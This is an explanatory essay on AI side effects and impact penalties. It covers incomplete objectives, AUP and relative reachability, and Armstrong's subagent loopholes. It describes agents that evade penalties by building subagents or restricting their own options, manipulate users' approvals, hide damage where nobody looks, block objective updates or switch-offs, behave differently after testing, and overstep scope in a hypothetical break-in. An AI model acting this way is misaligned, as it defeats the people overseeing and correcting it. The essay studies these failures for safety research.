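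Such questions may become more useful as models become more detailed. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that planning models learned from data may lead people to specify incomplete goals more often, because it is hard to consider all the ways the environment can change. But they add that a detailed model may also let a planner recognize side effects its users did not think of. Such a planner could supply the questions that Zhang and colleagues' method otherwise draws from a fixed list of features.

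Designers of software agents could use a simpler trigger and have the agent ask before any action that *Can You Undo It?* classifies as irreversible. The agent would then ask before deleting an important file, but also before deleting every worthless one. A user who has to approve hundreds of harmless deletions may stop reading the requests, so the agent would need some information about value to keep the number of questions manageable.

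An agent that asks also relies on the person who answers to recognize harm. In the chemical plant, asking the operator about releasing 1 kilogram of an unfamiliar compound helps only if the operator knows, or can find out, that the compound is toxic.

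## What happens when the agent is a highly capable optimizer

The robots in the earlier examples choose among a few routes, so a gap in their instructions leads to a dirty rug or a broken vase. A highly capable agent has far more ways to raise its score, including more that sacrifice something its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when pursuing such an incomplete objective makes the user arbitrarily worse off and analyze two remedies.

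### How leaving something out can ruin the outcome

In this model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The person gives the robot a proxy utility function that covers only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy utility is as high as possible. The person knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

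Suppose a person cares about three attributes of the world with a combined budget of 12, and their utility is $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}+\sqrt{x_3}$. The world starts at (2, 6, 4). The designer forgets $x_3$, so the robot maximizes $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$.

| Stage | State | Robot's score | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 6, 4) | 3.86 | 5.86 |
| The robot balances the first two attributes | (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
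| The robot also uses up the third | (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

A weak robot that stopped at the second stage would have helped the person, but a stronger one continues because every unit it takes from $x_3$ raises its score. If it splits those units equally between the other two attributes, the person is worse off than at the start once $x_3$ falls below about 1.8.

In this toy case, no attribute can be negative, so the person's utility can't fall below zero. The theorem's case has no such floor. Suppose instead that each attribute $x$ can go negative, like a bank balance, and contributes $-e^{-x}$ to utility. The starting utility is then about −0.16. At (9, 9, −6), which uses the same budget, utility is about −403, and the robot can lower it further.

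Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, the feasible states at or above any level of utility must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, an attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough.

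The proof starts from the feasible state that gives the robot its best score among those the person would find acceptable. From there, the robot could raise its score further by taking slightly more from the missing attribute and giving it to one in the proxy. Its highest possible score therefore lies outside the acceptable states, and a robot that optimizes completely will end up there, whatever algorithm it uses.

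Some omissions do no damage. If utility were $x_1+x_2+x_3$, moving units from one attribute to another would make no difference to the person. The damage comes from trade-offs that get worse as the robot continues, because each extra unit of what it increases is worth less relative to what it uses up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

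### Holding the rest still, or updating the objective

The first remedy is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If $x_3$ stays at 4 in the toy case, the robot stops at (4, 4, 4), with a utility of 6.00. Any gain in its score is then an equal gain for the person.

This is an idealized impact penalty, and its result depends on the world's starting state. The toy case reaches the best possible state only because $x_3$ started at its ideal value. From (2, 9, 1), where utility is 5.41, holding $x_3$ at 1 raises utility to 5.69, still below the maximum of 6. The remedy also assumes that the robot can hold constant many attributes that nobody has named. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

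The second remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because a robot could destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain, before the person responds. The best guarantee against such a robot comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as much as its gains require.

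The person should then put the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy. Sensitivity is how much utility changes per unit of resources. At (2, 6, 4), the sensitivities are about 0.35, 0.20 and 0.25, so the proxy should include $x_1$ and $x_3$. If the robot moves one unit from $x_2$ to $x_1$, utility rises to 5.97. But if the person never updates the proxy, the robot ends at (6, 0, 6), where utility is again 4.90.

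The guarantee therefore holds only near the current state, and the robot must not change the world faster than people can react. This requirement is harder to meet when the agent is more capable. If an agent can do a month's work in an hour, it can do far more damage between monthly reviews than a slower agent could.

Combining the remedies gives the best result in theory. In each round, the proxy covers the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others unchanged. Starting from (2, 9, 1), the first round leads to (2, 5, 5), with a utility of 5.89, and the next raises utility to 5.98. The process converges to the best state, but it requires the assumptions of both remedies.

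### Questions and feedback at higher capability

Querying and feedback are practical versions of the second remedy, since both let the person supply something the objective lacked. This is harder with a capable agent, partly because it can affect more things. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) describe an AI whose goal is to filter spam from an account. A weak system sorts the messages, but a powerful one could also achieve the goal by shutting down the internet. They point out that the list of safety conditions has to grow with the AI's influence.

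As Zhang and colleagues' agent becomes more capable, more features become relevant to its plans. If a robot can only push boxes, it has no reason to ask about the household's bank account. If it can also order goods and hire contractors, permission to spend money could improve its best plan, so the account becomes relevant. The agent still won't change any feature on its list without permission, so the direct result is more questions or less useful work rather than more harm. The danger is that its plans will have effects that the list leaves out.

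The user may also not understand the plan. Someone can judge whether a robot should be allowed to move a chair, but not necessarily whether a program should be allowed to change forty settings in a power grid. A yes-or-no permission to change a feature also covers every possible change to it. A user who allows changes to "position of the furniture" may imagine a chair moved to one side, but the agent may also put all the furniture on the lawn. A more capable agent is more likely to find a use for changes that the user permitted but never considered.

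Errors in learned penalties matter more for the same reason. Suppose the agent has a 1 percent chance of wrongly predicting that a harmful plan is harmless, independently for each plan. If it compares ten harmful plans that are all faster than the safe one, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one looks harmless. If it compares a thousand, this is almost certain. When a harmful plan looks harmless, the agent chooses it over the safe one because it is faster. The model of harm is equally accurate in both cases, but the stronger search is much more likely to find a plan that the model gets wrong.

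The agent may also gain by influencing the person. In the three-carpet example, a "yes" can save the robot 20 points. Zhang and colleagues' robot has no reason to seek that answer dishonestly, because it treats permissions as fixed facts that it can only discover. An agent that planned its conversations with the user as part of the task could learn which wording gets approval. An agent that learns to minimize complaints could break vases only where nobody looks.

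Updating the objective creates a similar conflict. In the toy case with $x_1$ and $x_3$ in the proxy, the robot scores 4.00 if the person stops it at (4, 4, 4) and 4.90 if nobody intervenes. A robot that looked ahead could gain 0.90 by preventing the person from intervening. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model pursues only its current proxy and does not try to prevent updates. They state that their solution depends on the person still being able to make changes.

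Finally, a household can let a robot learn to avoid rugs by dirtying one, but some harms are too severe to allow even once. Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method for preventing side effects must therefore come with guarantees before the agent first acts in the real world. Every test environment leaves out part of the world, and even simple tasks can go badly wrong. For example, a robot fetching coffee could trample a child. Experience with an earlier version doesn't remove the risk. If that version could take the same actions, its own first use was risky, and if it could take fewer, the new version's first use still is. Schimpf and Fluri also mention that an agent might behave well in testing and differently afterward.

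### Why AUP might discourage gaining power

Krakovna points out on AXRP that many imagined catastrophes are side effects. In the standard thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips, the AI turns the Earth into paperclips in pursuit of its goal. A general penalty on impact could prevent this without anyone having to foresee it.

Turner developed this argument for AUP, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goals. He conjectured in 2020 that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to gain power over its surroundings. Money, computing capacity and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal, so an agent that acquires them becomes much better able to pursue the auxiliary goals. If AUP penalizes that change heavily, the agent has less reason to take control from people, even if its own goal is wrong.

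For example, suppose an agent's average attainable utility is 0.2 if it does nothing. Doing its task the normal way raises this to 0.21 and earns a reward of 0.7. Copying itself to thousands of computers before doing the task raises it to 0.8 and earns a reward of 1. With AUP's scaling, the penalties are $0.05\lambda$ and $3\lambda$, so the agent prefers the normal method whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.10. Relative reachability in its usual form would not penalize the copying, because it counts only lost options.

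Lowering $\lambda$ from a high value, as Turner proposed, is safe if catastrophic plans have a much higher impact than reasonable ones. Suppose a reasonable plan earns 0.5 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan earns 1 with an impact of 10. The reasonable plan becomes worthwhile when $\lambda$ falls below 0.5, and the catastrophic one becomes the better choice only below about 0.06. But if the catastrophic plan had a measured impact of only 1.5, it would become worthwhile first, at about 0.67, and the agent would go straight from doing nothing to causing a catastrophe.

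The procedure therefore depends on the measure giving catastrophic plans a much higher score. It also depends on everyone using it. Turner acknowledged that a single developer could undo the protection by lowering $\lambda$ too far or dropping the penalty.

### Comparing the world with one that has no AI

Armstrong and Levinstein approached the same problem earlier and more abstractly. Like the later penalties, theirs subtracts a weighted impact, $\mu R$, from the value of the task, $u$. They limit $u$ so that no task is valuable enough to justify an enormous impact. To define a world without the AI, they imagine that the AI turns on only if a signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can therefore compare the future in which it is on, $X$, with the one in which it never starts, $\neg X$.

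They suggest several ways to measure the difference. One is to describe the world with billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V$ is a complete list of their values, the penalty is

$$R=\max_V |P(V\mid X)-P(V\mid \neg X)|.$$

The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. The AI only needs to estimate how its activity affects their probabilities, so nobody has to measure the facts themselves. Another measure is how much someone would have to observe about the future to tell whether the AI had been on. An AI that reorganized the planet would leave evidence everywhere, so it would be much easier to detect than one that changed little.

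An AI with no detectable effect isn't useful, so Armstrong and Levinstein also look for ways to permit particular effects. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector does so if the AI is off. The AI's penalty then compares only futures in which the recommended stock performs best. The random selector would pick the best stock one time in a thousand. The AI can pick it much more often, but the result should still resemble a world where the random selector happened to pick it.

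Their second example uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever the AI does, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Because both are actually on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each could then observe that its assumption is false.

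These proposals allow a large effect only when people can describe it beforehand. Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method should not prevent every high-impact action, because people may want a well-aligned AI to protect them from a dangerous one. A general penalty on impact would discourage this protection too.

Armstrong and Levinstein also doubt that a safe value of $\mu$ always exists. If people learn that the AI has done anything at all, the news could affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. An AI that predicted this would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. They warn that several AIs could each have a low impact but a large one together. *Low impact agency* (2023) likewise calls low impact a promising approach, at least in the medium term, but describes it as difficult even to define.

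### Accurate prediction and the pull toward inaction

More accurate predictions can make an impact penalty less useful. Weather and many other systems are chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for the candidate who wins, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want the choice of breakfast to count as a high impact, since any number of small events could have had the same effect.

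They deal with such cases by comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. Suppose a city has a 5 percent chance of a storm next month, and a robot is deciding whether to open a window. With an ordinary weather model, the robot predicts a 5 percent chance either way, so its estimated impact on the storm is zero. With a perfect model, it might predict a storm if it opens the window and none if it doesn't, so the same action now makes a difference of 100 percentage points.

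With perfect prediction, the formula above reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as one fact on the list changes, so the AI would receive the same penalty for changing a single share price as for destroying the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein mention softer versions of the formula and acknowledge that the AI's limited ability to predict makes their approach easier.

Lindner and colleagues extend the problem to later penalties. If ordinary actions such as moving around lead to very different futures, the agent will do nothing unless $\lambda$ is small. But a small $\lambda$ also weakens the penalty on real damage. It matters less if unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, lead to very different futures, because the agent can usually do its job without them.

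They reject making the agent worse at prediction, because the agent needs good predictions to avoid harm. Coarser descriptions of the world don't fully solve the problem either, because a hurricane shows up in even a very coarse description, and an advanced agent may develop its own, more detailed one. The measure needs to separate a change in ordinary weather from a disaster. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan similarly compares a butterfly that changes next year's weather with someone who deliberately sends a hurricane toward a city. Without information about what people value, it is hard to say why only the second should count.

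Schimpf and Fluri raise almost the opposite concern. They argue that nobody can measure a chaotic system precisely enough to predict it far ahead, so the simulations that several impact measures use to estimate delayed effects will be unreliable. Both problems can occur in the same agent, because chaotic systems such as the weather can still be predicted over short periods. The agent might predict next week accurately enough to find that almost any action has some large effect, but still miss a harmful effect ten years away.

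### Building an agent that the penalty does not cover

Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that a capable agent could also get around the penalty by building a subagent, which is another robot or program that does the work for it.

In his example, a robot receives a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The impact penalty depends on how easily the first robot could reach a red button. Under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, the robot can escape the penalty as follows:

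1. It assembles a subagent without legs, which does not affect how quickly the first robot could reach the red button.
2. It programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants done.
3. It attaches the legs and turns the subagent on. The first robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, because the subagent will not interfere during those two turns.
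4. The first robot does nothing from then on. Its action is now identical to the baseline, so its penalty is always zero.

After two turns, the subagent is free of the penalty. Simulating later consequences doesn't necessarily help, because the first robot can program the subagent to behave well if the first robot follows the simulated policy and to act without restriction otherwise. This trick fails if the simulated policy is also to do nothing, because the first robot would then be following it. In that case, the penalty works much like one that uses the inaction baseline.

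The inaction baseline leaves some restrictions in place. Suppose the first robot starts eight squares from the red button and the discount factor is 0.9. Its attainable utility for pressing the button is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. If it walks past one square from the button, that utility rises to 0.9, which adds 0.47 to its measured impact. If a subagent walks past instead, the first robot is still eight squares away and the measured impact is zero.

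The subagent can't press the red button without affecting the penalty. Being ready to press it on command would also affect the penalty, because the first robot could then get the button pressed by giving the order. So the first robot has to give up some control. The penalty was supposed to stop the robot from gaining the ability to press the button, but now it only stops the subagent from pressing it.

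This undermines AUP more than relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit gains in power as well as losses. Building a subagent can hide a gain, but it usually can't hide a loss. If the robot gives away its only legs and can no longer reach the red button, the penalty still applies unless the subagent obeys the robot's orders. Relative reachability is meant to prevent such losses, so most of its protection remains.

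These penalties depend on what the agent could do in the future, so according to Armstrong, an agent can reduce them even without a subagent by restricting its own future actions. A robot that made itself unable to turn toward the red button could walk past it without a penalty.

Armstrong's examples come from reasoning about small gridworlds, so they show that the loophole exists but not how often a trained agent would find it. Each additional auxiliary goal also adds constraints that the subagent must satisfy. Armstrong replies that a powerful agent also has more options, and that it only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. This is a reasonable argument against relying on AUP to contain a much more capable agent, but it matters less for agents that can't program another robot, such as a vacuum cleaner.

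### Turner's replies and later view

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a robust measure would need detailed rules about responsibility, like the ones people use to decide whether a parent is to blame for what a child breaks. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures already seemed to work in complex environments. But AUP's results in larger environments don't count against the subagent argument, because none of those agents could design another agent to do its work.

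Turner's more substantial reply was to change the penalty. An agent with arbitrary auxiliary goals might become much better at its own task without becoming measurably better at any of them. He therefore proposed penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

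$V_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent could expect for its own task from state $s$. The numerator compares this value after action $a$ with its value after doing nothing, and counts only increases. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. The agent can still collect rewards immediately, but it receives a penalty for putting itself in a stronger position to collect them later.

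This version is appealing because the agent can't hide the power most useful for its task, since any such power increases $V_R$. In the earlier off-switch test, Turner found that an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only if $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the original version without a model.

Armstrong described another loophole, which Turner credits to Ofer, a participant in the same discussion. An agent about to finish a subagent can program it to hold the agent back for one turn if finished on time, but not if finished a turn late. Finishing now and pausing for a turn then have the same value, because both waste one turn. The penalty's numerator is therefore zero, so finishing the subagent carries no penalty. Afterward the agent does nothing, and its penalty stays at zero.

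Turner largely accepted that an agent could exploit the measure by restricting its own future actions, but he expected this to be another solvable design problem. In 2020, he gave a 65 percent probability that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks with agents less capable than humans, but only a 25 percent probability that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

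He later became more doubtful about the approach. In October 2024, he wrote that AI had not developed as he imagined between 2018 and 2021, and that the uses he had suggested for impact measures now seemed quaint. He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and learning in simulated games, but it came largely from systems that learned language. He also rejected his earlier view that rewards describe the agent's goals. He now describes a reward as a signal that changes the system during training, and this training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximize reward.

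This change of view affects both sides of the subagent debate. If a trained agent doesn't try to minimize the formula, it may never look for Armstrong's loophole. But adding a penalty to the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will care about having a low impact, so designers would have to test how training changed its behavior.

### When an agent goes outside its scope

Suppose a capable agent testing the security of one company's computers also breaks into a supplier's computers, which are outside the scope of its task. Whether a gap in the agent's model explains the harm depends on whether anyone had told it that the supplier's computers were off limits.

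An agent may not know that a limit exists. The company may class the supplier as out of scope in its own records but not mention this in the agent's instructions. A filter that blocks the connection does hint at the limit, but the agent might treat it as a technical fault to work around. The break-in alone therefore doesn't show that the agent knew the supplier was out of scope.

If nobody had told the agent about the limit, the incomplete-model view explains its behavior well. It lacked information about permissions, like the agent in *The Missing Boundary* that deleted messages after losing the instruction to wait for confirmation. Clearer instructions or a requirement to ask first might have prevented the harm. If the agent's instructions included the limit, ignorance does not fully explain the behavior. The agent may have misunderstood the limit, lost track of it during a long task, or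 given it less weight than finishing the task. Answering more questions would not fix that last problem.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running the same task with the limits stated clearly, stated only at the start of a long session, and not stated at all. They could also ask the agent to list its limits just before the decisive action. If it listed them correctly and then broke them, it already had the information, so the designers would need to strengthen its training or restrict its access.
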